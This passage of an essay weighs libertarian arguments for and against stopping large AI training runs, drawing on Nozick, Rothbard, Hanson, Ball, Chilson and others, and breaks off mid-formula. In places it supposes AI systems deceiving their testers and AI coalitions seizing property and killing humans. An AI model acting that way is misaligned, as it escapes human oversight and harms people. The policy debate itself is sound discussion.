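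He was left with three ways to treat a risky act. Society could forbid it, allow it if the actor compensates anyone actually harmed, or allow it if the actor pays everyone exposed to the danger. Since nobody can compensate the dead, he suggested that for risks of death the next best thing might be to pay everyone exposed. This amounts to apocalypse insurance, and his main worry was the enormous cost of calculating and making so many payments. For ordinary deaths he had a cheaper method. People could sell a company the right to collect the compensation if someone killed them, and so enjoy the money while they were alive. But that method fails for extinction because it needs survivors to pay and to collect, so society can only forbid the act or make the developer pay everyone in advance.

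Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. His example is an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Almost everyone drives, so forbidding him puts him at a serious disadvantage, and those who gain safety from the ban should help pay for his taxis. But residents owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer they stop from using a dangerous process if he has other profitable ways to work.

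A company training the largest AI systems resembles the manufacturer. A university blocked ten years later by Yudkowsky's falling limit on computing power may be more like the epileptic, if nearly everyone relies on that much computing by then. Nozick would probably say that the university was owed compensation, and the op-ed offers none.

### Whether an unproven risk is aggression

Stricter libertarians think Nozick was wrong to let people use force against risk. The economist Murray Rothbard, the leading free-market anarchist of Nozick's time, complained that once this is allowed "the sky is the limit." In a 1982 essay carried by Mises Daily, Rothbard argued that nobody may use force until another person has begun an overt act against someone's body or property. He quoted the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who wrote that the act must be "more than 'risky'" and that the person must intend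 a crime. In Rothbard's view, the accuser must prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt, and a court that is unsure should do nothing.

By this test nobody may touch the AI developer. He intends no crime and has attacked no one, and nobody can prove beyond a reasonable doubt that his system will. A commenter on Soares's essay makes the same point with Rothbard's warning that "all manner of tyranny" follows once people may act on threats that are "vague and future." The commenter adds that Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard, sees no violation in flying planes over houses and accepts nuclear power too, so the airplane in Soares's argument would not persuade him. The lead dust may not persuade this school either. According to Econlib, Rothbard wanted the victim of an invisible pollutant to prove actual harm before a court could stop the factory. (The commenter thought all this counted against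 Rothbard's theory and not in favor of building the AI.)

Rothbard knew that waiting for an overt act before using force is dangerous. He answered that life is always risky, and that the law can only move risk from one person to another. If people must wait, they are less safe from attackers but safer from armed neighbors who are merely nervous. This answer is reasonable for muggings but works less well for extinction risk, because the developer would die with everyone else, so stopping him doesn't simply move the danger of death onto him. Rothbard also relies on courts that step in after somebody has acted, and no courts would be left after an extinction.

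The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues in *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle* that a strict ban on aggression can't handle risk. He borrows a case from the economist David Friedman, in which someone puts one bullet in a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at your head and pulls the trigger. Zwolinski sees only two rules that fit the strict principle. Either no risk is aggression until it does harm, and the shooter may go ahead, or every risk is aggression, and nobody may fly a plane over a town. A reply published by the Mises Institute holds that the principle needn't be all-or-nothing, because a society's conventions can settle which risks count as aggression. This works for cars and planes, which people have lived with for generations, but no society has had time to form a convention about superintelligence.

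Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, sides with Rothbard but tries to make his line more robust. He distinguishes an aggressive action, such as an armed robber trying to enter a house, from an action that only makes aggression more likely, such as known robbers meeting for pizza. People may defend themselves against the robber at the door without calculating probabilities. Warren would also let someone kill a mad scientist to save the world. But he admits in a note that his distinction would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. If Yudkowsky is right, a large training run is a dangerous science experiment run by people who mean no harm, so Warren's distinction does not settle the case.

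Another commenter on the essay tried to reach this conclusion in steps, using the example of a neighbor named Bob. Bob stacks dynamite against your house, on his own side of the boundary, and insists that it is decoration. You may surely stop him before he lights the fuse. Bob then builds a homemade nuclear reactor out of scientific curiosity. He wishes you no harm, but he is much more confident in his skill than you are. The commenter thinks you may stop this too, if a reasonable person would be highly confident that it was likely to hurt you badly. In a well-run society, a board of tough inspectors could approve the safe reactors, and a reasonable person would leave those alone.

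This seems the best libertarian route to Soares's conclusion, because it starts from self-defense, which even Rothbard allows. But it drops Rothbard's requirement of intent, and the commenter concedes that "reasonable" could stretch to justify a great deal. Another commenter, sympathetic to libertarianism, disliked Soares's proposal for a similar reason, objecting that it punishes people for harm someone expects them to cause and that lawmakers with that much discretion could turn it on activities that ought to be free.

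### Scale and consent

Everything people do puts some risk on others, so a principle that stops the AI developer might stop everyone. In *Does the non-aggression principle prohibit all pollution, including industry, driving, and flashlights?*, Zwolinski says that banning all pollution to which others haven't consented would end most industry and driving, along with wood fires and radio. In the discussion under Soares's essay, one reader complained that anybody who wants to restrict a libertarian can make up an externality, such as by forbidding hamburgers because of the climate, or gay sex because God will send a hurricane. Others replied that people should pay for real costs and ignore imaginary ones, and that courts should decide which costs are real. But whether superintelligence is dangerous is itself a disputed question about cause and effect, and a court would have to settle it before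 any harm had happened.

Soares's supporters can still argue that AI differs from driving. Nozick discusses a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each gains the same freedom in return. A pedestrian puts up with drivers partly because he drives too. Hardly anyone can train a superintelligence, so most people would bear the risk without gaining a matching freedom. They might get other benefits, such as longer lives, and one commenter on the essay asked whether readers would accept a 16 percent chance of death within ten years for a better chance of living a thousand years. Some would, but they can consent only for themselves, and they can't accept the risk without imposing it on neighbors who would refuse.

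The other difference is scale. When a plane crashes into a house, survivors can sue the airline, but extinction would leave no one to sue. A libertarian quoted by one commenter says that people who fear plane crashes can move somewhere safer, but moving wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence. The difference in scale doesn't settle where Nozick's line belongs, but it may not need to, since a 10 percent chance of killing everyone is past any line a sensible person would draw. If the chance were one in a million, AI would be much more like an airplane, and the argument would have little force. Critics who doubt that the risk is large can therefore accept Soares's principle and still reject the shutdown.

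### Who may be stopped

If the risk is as large as Yudkowsky thinks, Soares's argument justifies force against the people who order the dangerous training run, and probably against a company that knowingly rents them the machines. Under Nozick's rule, defenders may use force up to *f*(*H*) + *r* × *H*, where *H* is the harm that someone threatens, *r* is his responsibility for it on a scale from 0 to 1, and *f*(*H*) is at least as large as *H*. Even someone with no responsibility may therefore face force as great as the harm he would cause. This hardly limits force when the harm is extinction, but Nozick also says that defenders may use no more force than they need, so they may not bomb a laboratory that a court order would close.

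The argument applies only to certain harms. One commenter in the same discussion imagined AI systems that never attack anyone but slowly become better than people at every job and outbid them for land and everything else. The commenter thought a libertarian would have to call this fair competition, however badly it ended for the humans.

It also doesn't apply to chip owners whom the op-ed's register would cover but who put nobody at risk, since they owe nobody a premium. Rothbard wrote that merely having a weapon is not an assault, and a graphics card is less threatening than a gun. Registering every buyer and closing every large cluster might be the only way to stop the dangerous developers, but that argument rests on necessity, not on anything these owners have done.

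Soares's argument gives the allied states a claim against the developer of a rogue data center, but not against bystanders whom an airstrike might kill. In the Mises Daily essay, Rothbard imagines that Jones attacks Smith, and that Smith, shooting back in self-defense, accidentally hits a bystander named Brown. Rothbard says Smith has committed aggression against Brown and is liable for it, and that Brown would have had the right to shoot Smith first if he had been quick enough. A cleaner at the data center is in Brown's position, except that the pilots would know beforehand that the bomb was likely to kill people like her. By Rothbard's reasoning, she could rightfully shoot down the plane. Similarly, Warren would kill the mad scientist but would not torture an innocent child to save the world from blackmailers. Because the cleaner has imposed no risk on anyone, a libertarian who would still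 order the strike needs the catastrophe exception.

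## Readers who distrust government and made an exception for AI

Soares wanted to show that a libertarian can ask for a shutdown without making an exception. Others in Yudkowsky's circle distrust government and knowingly ask it to regulate AI anyway. One of them, who writes on LessWrong as RobertM, explained why in a short post called "Why libertarians are advocating for regulation on AI." LessWrong's index *Regulation and AI Risk* dates the post to 14 June 2023, eleven weeks after the op-ed. RobertM had noticed that some people online were confused to see libertarians calling for regulation. He thought the explanation was fairly obvious, but wanted one he could point them to.

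### Slowness as a benefit

RobertM mostly has consequentialist libertarians in mind and mentions rights-based libertarians only briefly. Soares's argument about harm imposed on others is more directly relevant to them.

Regulation makes it more expensive to run a business or do research, so it often slows technological progress and economic growth. Libertarians object because progress and growth are usually good. But someone who expects one technology to kill everyone, possibly within a decade or a few decades, wants regulation to slow that technology down.

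Calling this an exception is a little misleading for a consequentialist libertarian, who has no side constraint to suspend. He still thinks governments are clumsy. RobertM argues that they are clumsy in familiar ways, and that a government is not a "malicious genie" that will find the worst reading of every request. A government will sometimes make things worse, for example by speeding AI up, but very often it will slow things down.

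The libertarian RobertM describes doesn't believe that legally required safety tests would catch a dangerous superintelligence and stop its release, or that officials will work out what AI systems ought to value. He wants time for researchers to solve the technical problem of alignment. RobertM puts Yudkowsky in a separate category because his demand is so specific, but thinks he also wants time. A moratorium would allow a crash program to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve alignment.

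People who distrust officials may even have reason to prefer a blunt ban to careful rules. A regulator has to understand a system to judge whether it is safe, but enforcing a ceiling on computing power mainly requires counting chips. *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shares the economist's case against extensive AI regulation, which draws on the history of attempts to predict and regulate effects on society. His criticism applies more strongly to rules on hiring software than to a ceiling, which depends on a single prediction, though an enormous one.

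### Which objections reach them

RobertM thinks most objections to his position miss its cruxes, LessWrong's term for points that would change someone's mind if he turned out to be wrong about them. The most common objection is that governments ruin whatever they touch. He agrees, but he expects them to do so mostly by delaying AI development, which is what he wants.

RobertM also set aside the objection that intervention would centralize power. A commenter thought this was a mistake, and asked him to imagine that AI research soon produces systems as clever as Einstein or von Neumann and then stalls. Humanity would survive, and it would matter a great deal who controlled the systems. The commenter said that if RobertM couldn't explain why centralization would be bad in that case, he didn't understand the people he was answering. RobertM replied that many libertarians do think centralized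 power is often harmful, but that saying so to a libertarian who expects extinction is a non sequitur. He said the critic would have to show how centralization would work against that libertarian's own goals.

A critic could challenge this position on its own terms in two ways. He could argue that extinction is much less likely than these libertarians believe, since the rest of their case depends on that belief. Or he could accept their fear but argue that asking governments for help makes human survival less likely, because officials would shorten the time available or make alignment harder to solve.

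The LessWrong writer 1a3orn tried the second approach three weeks later in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of very short stories in which regulation backfires. Some of the stories contradict each other, and 1a3orn did not expect all of them to happen, but strongly expected to see more than one of their patterns if heavy regulation passed.

A commenter on RobertM's post made a more detailed argument of this kind. He cared more about how much good work researchers do than about how many years they have, and would rather have 10 million researchers for 30 years (300 million years of work) than 10 researchers for 3,000 years (30,000 years of work). He argued that an early delay mostly adds years when few people are working on alignment, so stopping semiconductor production for a year in 2003 would have postponed AI by a year but contributed almost nothing to safety.

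He thought a halt to large training runs was the worst kind of delay. Researchers would keep finding better methods and companies would keep buying chips for when the pause ended, so AI might then advance suddenly. During the pause, safety researchers would have no stronger systems on which to test their ideas.

The commenter was criticizing the six-month letter, and Yudkowsky's proposal avoids some of those objections. An indefinite ban has no end date to prepare for, and a falling ceiling on computing power is meant to offset better training methods. But the ban would still keep safety researchers from working with stronger systems, so someone who thinks alignment research advances mostly by experiment has a good reason to reject it, even if he fears AI as much as Yudkowsky does.

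### A counterexample in percentages

RobertM's post also includes a footnote with an argument against his own conclusion, an example of someone who fears extinction and should still oppose regulation. He credits it to Drake Thomas, who gave him detailed comments. In the example, superintelligence arrives in about ten years without intervention, with a 90 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a utopia led by a technology executive. With intervention, it arrives in about twenty years and the chance of extinction falls to 80 percent. In the other 20 percent, somebody controls the system, but three quarters of those futures are authoritarian.

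| | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 90% | 80% |
| Survival under an authoritarian regime | 0% | 15% |
| Good outcome | 10% | 5% |
| Time until superintelligence | 10 years | 20 years |

Humanity's chance of surviving doubles, but the chance of a future worth hoping for falls by half. Thomas concluded that a person with these beliefs wouldn't want the regulation.

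His conclusion depends on how bad the authoritarian future is. Suppose a libertarian gives extinction a value of 0, a good outcome a value of 1, and the authoritarian future a value of *d*. The expected value is 0.10 without intervention and 0.05 + 0.15*d* with it, so intervention is better only if *d* is greater than one third. Thomas counted only the good futures, which is the same as setting *d* to zero.

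A libertarian who thinks permanent subjection is about as bad as death will agree with Thomas. If he thinks it is worse, *d* is negative and the case against regulation is stronger still. Another libertarian may hate dictatorship just as sincerely but think that most people who have lived under one were glad to be alive, and that regimes sometimes fall. If he sets *d* at one half, intervention is worth 0.125 and he should support it. The two disagree about *d*, though they share a theory of government and accept all the numbers in the example.

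The delay could also matter. Both of them expect that superintelligence will probably kill them, and intervention gives everyone alive about ten more years before that. Someone who counts those years might support intervention even if *d* is somewhat below a third. But intervention also delays the utopia by ten years, and some people who would have lived to see it will die before it arrives.

The share of controlled futures that turn out authoritarian matters more than either of these. If it were half instead of three quarters, the chance of a good outcome would be 10 percent with or without intervention, and even someone who sees no difference between tyranny and extinction would have no reason to object. The result in RobertM's own footnote therefore depends on the worry about centralized power, which he had called unpersuasive. Thomas met the demand in the reply to the commenter by showing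 how centralization could defeat the libertarian's goals. His figure of three quarters was only an illustration, and how likely governments are to abuse this kind of power is a separate question.

For a rights-based libertarian the whole calculation is beside the point.

### A conditional yes

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, wrote one of the most careful early responses to the op-ed. He considered separately whether the proposal follows from Yudkowsky's beliefs and whether those beliefs are right. Libertarian readers also have to separate these questions, though Mowshowitz did not argue as a libertarian.

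On the first, he thought anyone who shares Yudkowsky's beliefs about the danger should agree that Yudkowsky was making "the only known sane proposal." If further large training runs will kill everyone and nothing else can prevent it, the only remaining option is a worldwide ban with real enforcement.

Mowshowitz shared most of Yudkowsky's worries but was less certain that AI would cause extinction. He thought the chance was substantial, but he saw several ways things might turn out better, chiefly that dangerous systems might be harder to build than people expected. He still strongly favored slowing or stopping very large training runs and limiting their size worldwide. But he did not think such limits were the only path with a real chance of survival, so he wasn't sure he would focus his own effort on them, and he was willing to sacrifice less for them than Yudkowsky was.

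He was also more hopeful about a ban than Yudkowsky's critics. He thought countries could enforce one without turning America into a dystopia, and probably without having to bomb anything. He expected China to see a deal as in its interest. He added that most people should not support the proposal as written, because they don't expect such systems soon or aren't worried about them. But he cited a poll in which 46 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end human life, and thought such people might reasonably want less of it.

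Mowshowitz makes the exception a matter of degree by telling readers to favor as much restriction as their own estimate of the danger supports, whereas Thomas's example offers a choice between regulating and not regulating. On Mowshowitz's advice, a libertarian could accept a limit on training runs but refuse the airstrike. He would then have to explain how to enforce the limit against a government that ignores it.

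Mowshowitz would have kept the international ban but cut the two sentences that critics quoted most, evidently those about airstrikes and nuclear exchange, even though this would have made the essay less stark and explicit. Many critics loudly treated the essay as a call for violence, and he thought those sentences had made it easier to attack. He also criticized Yudkowsky for answering every hypothetical question put to him afterwards, and thought at least two of the answers were both wrong and unwise to give.

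He was less sure that the boldness had failed, since the essay had reached the White House briefing room. His own version might have frightened fewer people, but a reader who distrusts government would have learned less from it about the enforcement.

### Why the libertarians in this debate are so gloomy

RobertM observed that libertarians who call for AI regulation tend to be more pessimistic about humanity's chances than others who call for it. A commenter pointed out that this could be a selection effect, since libertarians generally hate regulation and one who asks for it must be very pessimistic about AI.

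A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect, which statisticians call Berkson's bias, can be. Suppose 100 libertarians and 100 other people have the same views about AI: in each group, 10 are nearly certain of disaster, 30 are moderately worried and 60 are calm. If libertarians call for regulation only when they are nearly certain of disaster, while the others do so when they are at least moderately worried, then 10 libertarians and 40 of the others will call for it. All 10 of those libertarians will be nearly certain of disaster, compared with only 10 of the 40 others. Anyone who listened only to the people calling for regulation would conclude that libertarians are much more worried about AI, even though the two groups have the same views.

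One commenter in the same discussion agreed that selection was probably part of the explanation, but suggested that the pattern also appears among people who aren't calling for regulation. Either way, RobertM and Yudkowsky are poor evidence of what libertarians in general think about AI. Their willingness to make an exception also doesn't show that the danger is real, since a large enough group will always contain a few people who are nearly certain of disaster, whether or not they are right. Another commenter doubted there was anything to explain. He said most people he knew expected professed libertarians to demand regulation all the time, just as they expected everyone to violate their professed values.

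### How libertarian the rationalists are

Rationalists, the community of readers and writers that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong, have a reputation for libertarian politics. One writer described the Bay Area branch as full of libertarians who love technology, and said their low opinion of governments led them to assume that governments would do nothing about AI. The writer shared some of this bias but expected governments to act, because they usually regulate frightening new technologies, though often without much thought.

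"Hive" overstates the libertarian presence on LessWrong. In the site's *2022 Survey Results*, libertarians were the largest political group at 33.9 percent, ahead of liberals at 27.3 percent, but only about 165 people answered that question. A year later nearly 500 did, and liberals led libertarians 32.3 percent to 25.2 percent. The organizer suspected that allowing write-in labels in 2022 had distorted that year's result, so the difference may not reflect a change in anyone's views.

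Other answers from the 2023 survey help explain why this group readily made an exception. Almost 64 percent leaned toward consequentialism, and only 5.5 percent toward deontology, the family of moral theories that includes side constraints. Agreement that government knows well how to balance costs and benefits averaged 2.0 out of 5. So most respondents doubted that government was competent, but few would have said that a right forbids it to act.

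None of this shows whether the libertarians among them want AI stopped. There appears to be no published breakdown of support for a pause by political identity for LessWrong or for Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many of the same readers. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports that 5,975 people took Astral Codex Ten's survey and about 5,500 of them let the blog publish their answers. That is easily enough people to compare support across political identities, if the survey asked about a pause.

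The nearest evidence comes from a survey of alignment researchers. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) questioned about 125 of them, nearly all recruited through LessWrong. Roughly two thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development, and about 55 percent called themselves progressive to some extent. At least a tenth of the sample must therefore have supported a pause or slowdown without calling themselves progressive, though they need not have been libertarian. Respondents' scores for how much they valued liberty were spread fairly evenly around the middle of the scale.

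Support was also lower among more experienced researchers. Williams, a reader who explored the same data, found that about 55 percent of the researchers who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75 percent of those who had not. A survey of volunteers can't establish why, and it provides no evidence about the many libertarians who never think about alignment.

### A narrower exception

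Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, makes an exception for AI without expecting it to cause human extinction. In his 2026 essay *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he calls himself a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy" and describes the state as a tragic necessity. He rejects nearly every proposal in AI policy, including rules on algorithmic discrimination, algorithmic pricing and misinformation. He also opposes pauses and bans on AI development, so he would oppose both the six-month letter and the op-ed.

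Ball accepts regulation only for catastrophic risks, by which he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced AI system. His definition excludes the system itself trying to kill anyone. He has in mind cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants, which he thinks existing systems might already make possible, and biological weapons, which he expects to follow soon.

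He reasons that mass death and destruction are very bad, and that the state has a legitimate role here because national defense is among its main purposes. He adds that companies have too little incentive to prevent such harm, because even a disaster well short of extinction could cause more damage than they could pay for. If someone used a model from the AI company Anthropic to do $5 trillion of damage, the victims could not recover most of it from the company, which Ball values at $800 billion.

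Ball thinks his fourth reason may be the most important. Once AI systems can serve as weapons, the national security agencies will get involved whether libertarians like it or not, and he fears they will try to keep the technology for themselves. He calls that "the ultimate dystopia to avoid." Most libertarians who share the fear have responded by denying that the catastrophic risks exist, which in his view delays the agencies' involvement a little at best. He would rather they helped define the state's role while they can still keep it narrow. He proposes creating private institutions that stand between the government and the AI companies.

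None of this requires a catastrophe exception, because Nozick's nightwatchman state already had an army, and Ball mostly wants it to defend people against a new kind of attacker. RobertM wanted regulation because it slows AI down, whereas Ball wants regulation that lets development continue and keeps the government from taking it over.

The two of them could agree about how governments behave and still disagree about the ban, because their estimates of the danger are so different. Suppose the chance of extinction is 2 percent and a worldwide ban would remove it completely. Someone who regards a lasting dictatorship as no better than extinction should still refuse the ban if he thinks it has more than a 2 percent chance of producing one. If the chance of extinction is 90 percent, as Thomas estimates, a ban that worked completely would justify a far larger risk of dictatorship.

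Ball writes that he is skeptical of existential risk and that nobody can prove a negative, but he doesn't say how likely he thinks extinction is and gives no argument for his skepticism in the essay. One reader asked why he was skeptical when Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known scientists in the field, had been expressing concern for years.

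## The refusal: extinction has not been shown likely enough

Ball didn't say why he doubts that AI will cause extinction, but other libertarians have given reasons for similar doubts. Several of them write for Reason, the main American libertarian magazine, or teach economics at George Mason University. They spend little time on whether preventing a catastrophe could ever justify overriding a right, because they don't think anyone has shown that AI is likely to cause one.

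### Forecasters who were wrong before

Ronald Bailey, Reason's science correspondent, rejected the six-month pause in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause'* (2023), the day after TIME published the op-ed. He took up Yudkowsky's larger demand in Reason's July issue, in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023). He argues there that people are terrible at foresight, especially at foreseeing an apocalypse.

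Bailey's main evidence is a list of predictions that he counts as failed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell told Playboy in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. Five years later, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. S. Dillon Ripley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, expected three quarters of all animal species to be gone by 2000. The petroleum geologist Colin Campbell warned in 2002 that a peak in oil production would bring war, starvation and possibly human extinction. Bailey recommends treating fears about AI with similar skepticism.

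*Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk* (2023), by Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, cites an earlier forecast by Bertrand Russell, who expected in 1951 that human life would end before 2000 unless a single government held all the major weapons of war. The world did not unite, and people survived. Thierer thinks a world government would have created existential dangers of its own, which Russell never seriously considered. The comparison with the op-ed is apt because Yudkowsky also thinks survival depends on governments acting together in a way they never have.

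But if a forecast of extinction had been correct, nobody would be left to read the record. If there were a hundred planets, each with its own Russell, and the odds on each really were three to one against survival, about 25 would survive, and on all 25 a columnist could point out that the doomsayer was wrong. Bailey could therefore have written the same column whether or not Russell's odds were sensible.

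This reply applies only to forecasts of extinction. Billions of people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted, or the loss of animals Ripley predicted, and could have confirmed them. Those forecasts failed, which is fair evidence that eminent people sometimes exaggerate disasters. But Bailey chose his examples because they failed. To learn how often such warnings are wrong, he would also have to count the ones that came true.

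The economist Bryan Caplan put a related challenge to Yudkowsky years before the op-ed. Caplan (2016) recounts that he had named hostile AI as one of several disasters he thought unlikely, and had asked people who fear only some of them why they find those so much more compelling than the rest. Yudkowsky answered by asking which of his premises Caplan denied, starting with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any goal. Examining the premises is a better way to argue about AI, because Campbell's mistake about oil has no bearing on whether the orthogonality thesis is true.

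### What the bets reveal

The two men then made a bet. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The pessimist is paid first because he could not collect if the world ended. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) describes a second bet on the same terms, in which Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250 and Colburn will owe $500. Caplan still scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI, but he grants that a pessimist should now think it more foreseeable, because AI has developed faster since 2017 than most people expected.

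The first bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes. He is in effect borrowing at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, and many people who don't fear AI borrow on worse terms. Colburn's bet is stronger evidence of his beliefs, because he is in effect borrowing for less than four years at a rate of at least 18 percent. If he could otherwise borrow at 5 percent above inflation, the bet makes financial sense for him only if he thinks the chance of the world ending before 2030 is about 39 percent or higher.

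Caplan adds that he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his final years. But a person who expects extinction in twenty years gains nothing from a loan due in five, and one who thinks extinction can still be prevented might want to protect his credit in case it is. At most, the challenge shows that some doomers are less certain than they sound, not that they are wrong.

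### Trial and error

Bailey also thinks that people learn mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. The open letter asked developers to be confident in advance that a system's effects would be good, which he calls a demand for nearly perfect foresight. He prefers OpenAI's plan, as Altman described it in early 2023, to release less powerful systems first and learn from them, so that fewer situations allow only "one shot to get it right."

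He finds support in Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI for years. Hanson wrote in Reason's May 2023 issue that future AI systems might fail in new ways, and people might then want new controls. But he argued that nobody could sensibly design those controls before knowing what the failures looked like.

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, makes this into a general rule. He favors "permissionless innovation," a default freedom to develop new technology, over the precautionary principle, which holds a technology back until a regulator approves it. Precaution has costs that are easy to miss, because nobody sees the products that a ban prevented. He cites the claim that regulation stopped Americans from learning by experience in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. He also warns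 that blocking AI could create existential risks by depriving people of technology that might protect them from other dangers. (Thierer is less reliable on the op-ed itself. He writes that Yudkowsky suggested striking data centers "potentially even with nuclear weapons," which Yudkowsky had denied in March.)

Thierer does accept precaution for a few uses, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. So he agrees that some dangers justify limits before the harm occurs, although in his example people need protection from the state.

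Trial and error requires a second trial, as Yudkowsky pointed out in the op-ed when he compared AI to ordinary engineering. Hanson acknowledges this when he says that one can imagine "crazy scenarios" in which today is the only day to prevent Armageddon, but he doesn't believe that anyone is living in one. They therefore disagree about whether the failures of weak systems will teach people enough about strong ones. If a company releases ten systems, each a little more capable than the last, and fixes the faults in all of them, it has learned a lot about the eleventh if the eleventh fails in similar ways. But testers can't learn how to catch a system that is good at deception by practicing on systems that are too weak to deceive them.

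### Hanson's rival forecast

Hanson replied to the op-ed in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023). He expects mostly gradual change, with many organizations supplying competing AI systems, and laws and customers pushing those systems to behave well. If a system's aims go wrong, its makers and customers usually suffer first, so they have good reason to test it often, including for deception. He compares the worst failures to military coups, or to managers who steal from a company's owners. Where outsiders might be hurt more than the makers, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

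He doesn't rule out AI killing most people. In what he calls a "grabby" revolution, a coalition of AI systems and their allies seizes everyone else's property, and most humans die. He thinks such revolutions are rare among humans mainly because they are hard to organize and because anyone who starts one has to fear becoming the next victim. He considers morality a less important reason, so it matters less if AI systems have none.

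Hanson goes further than Bailey's list by saying what he expects to happen instead. If no system ever gets far ahead of the others, Yudkowsky's comparison with a child playing Stockfish is misleading, because the child would have other chess programs on his side. But liability insurance can't cover extinction, for the reasons Soares gave. Fear of being robbed next would also restrain AI systems only if they expected to be treated like the humans they had robbed, and they might instead trust one another to take only from people.

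In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson credits past progress partly to people's ignorance of where it was leading. Now that people can imagine one big change clearly, he fears the world will vote to stop it, then the next one, until progress ends. On this view, a mistaken ban would also block later inventions, because people would have learned to forbid them.

### Who has to prove what

Neil Chilson, who has written with Thierer against licensing AI, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Reason's February/March 2026 issue. His review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, argues that the book's extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, but that the book offers only thought experiments and unexamined premises. He is equally critical of its proposals to forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best GPUs without oversight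 and to have an international coalition destroy rogue data centers. Yudkowsky and Soares say this would make little difference to most people's lives, which Chilson calls "astoundingly casual authoritarianism."

Chilson mainly objects to the book's definition of intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. Google Maps can predict a commute but can't clear the traffic, and an economist can understand a market without running it. Including steering in the definition makes every very intelligent system dangerous by definition, so the authors have assumed what they needed to prove. He says that language models only predict, and that when companies turn them into agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), programmers write the parts that set goals and make plans, using methods people can understand.

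The point about definitions is good, but by late 2026 his description of agents was hard to defend. Although programmers write the software that connects a model to its tools, companies also train the model by rewarding it for finishing tasks, so its choice of what to do next comes largely from the same unreadable numbers that worried Yudkowsky in 2023.

Chilson also argues that people have long lived with powerful things they don't fully understand. Nobody designed the market as a whole, yet it predicts shortages, directs resources and has made people rich. A superintelligence would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that respond to whatever it does, some of which no computer could predict, however fast. That is a reason to doubt that it could control everything, but it would not need such control to kill people. Humans wiped out the dodo without understanding its ecology.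 Markets are also made up of people who want to stay alive, so it is less surprising that markets have served them well.

Tyler Cowen, another economist at George Mason, wants people who worry about AI extinction to make a more convincing case and thinks they are too willing to empower the state over "a risk that is far from certain," according to an EconTalk episode description he quotes in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). On the podcast, he said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end, since many models exist for COVID and climate change.

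A simple model of extinction risk doesn't settle much because its result varies widely with its inputs. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that someone builds a superintelligence, a 50 percent chance that it then has dangerous aims, and a 50 percent chance that people then fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a 20 percent chance of extinction. If the last two figures are 10 and 25 percent, the result is 2 percent. Nobody can check these inputs against past cases, as epidemiologists can with past epidemics, because there have been no superintelligences. For a total of 99 percent, Yudkowsky would need to be about 99.7 percent certain of each of the three steps. A single chain of steps would understate the risk, however, if there were many separate routes to disaster.

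Two days before the op-ed, Cowen had written that nobody is good at predicting the long-term results of radical technological change, "Not you, not Eliezer, not Sam Altman." In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect it to be fine. If people have no idea when something will arrive, it sometimes arrives soon. Cowen's essay, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, also says that most living Americans have never experienced a truly radical technological change. If so, Bailey's examples from the 1960s and 1970s may be a poor guide to AI.

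Cowen has a better argument about who should decide. In *Second-guess AI 'experts'* (2023), he recalls that public-health officials, trained to put safety above everything else, often had the dominant voice during the pandemic, while schools stayed closed for far too long. A researcher who understands how an AI system might kill people doesn't necessarily know what a worldwide ban would cost. This is a reason to hear from economists and diplomats before any bombing, but it doesn't show that the researcher's estimate of the danger is too high.

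Some critics who weren't libertarians also found the evidence thin. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI to work on AI safety, called Yudkowsky's position consistent and said that its conclusions followed from its premises. But he found "a few too many gaps" in the story that begins with a training run and ends with the death of his children. He could as easily imagine it ending with AI saving the world, and he couldn't see why the deadly ending was a thousand or a million times likelier. A commenter replied that even odds would be enough to justify Yudkowsky's plan.

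### The break-even sum

The commenter's claim can be checked with a short calculation, at least for someone who only wants as few people as possible to die. Let *p* be the chance of extinction without a ban, and *r* the share of that chance that the ban removes. Let *q* be the added chance of nuclear war, since a strike on a nuclear power might provoke one, and *d* the share of humanity that the war would kill. The ban lowers the expected number of deaths only if

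*p* × *r* > *q* × *d*

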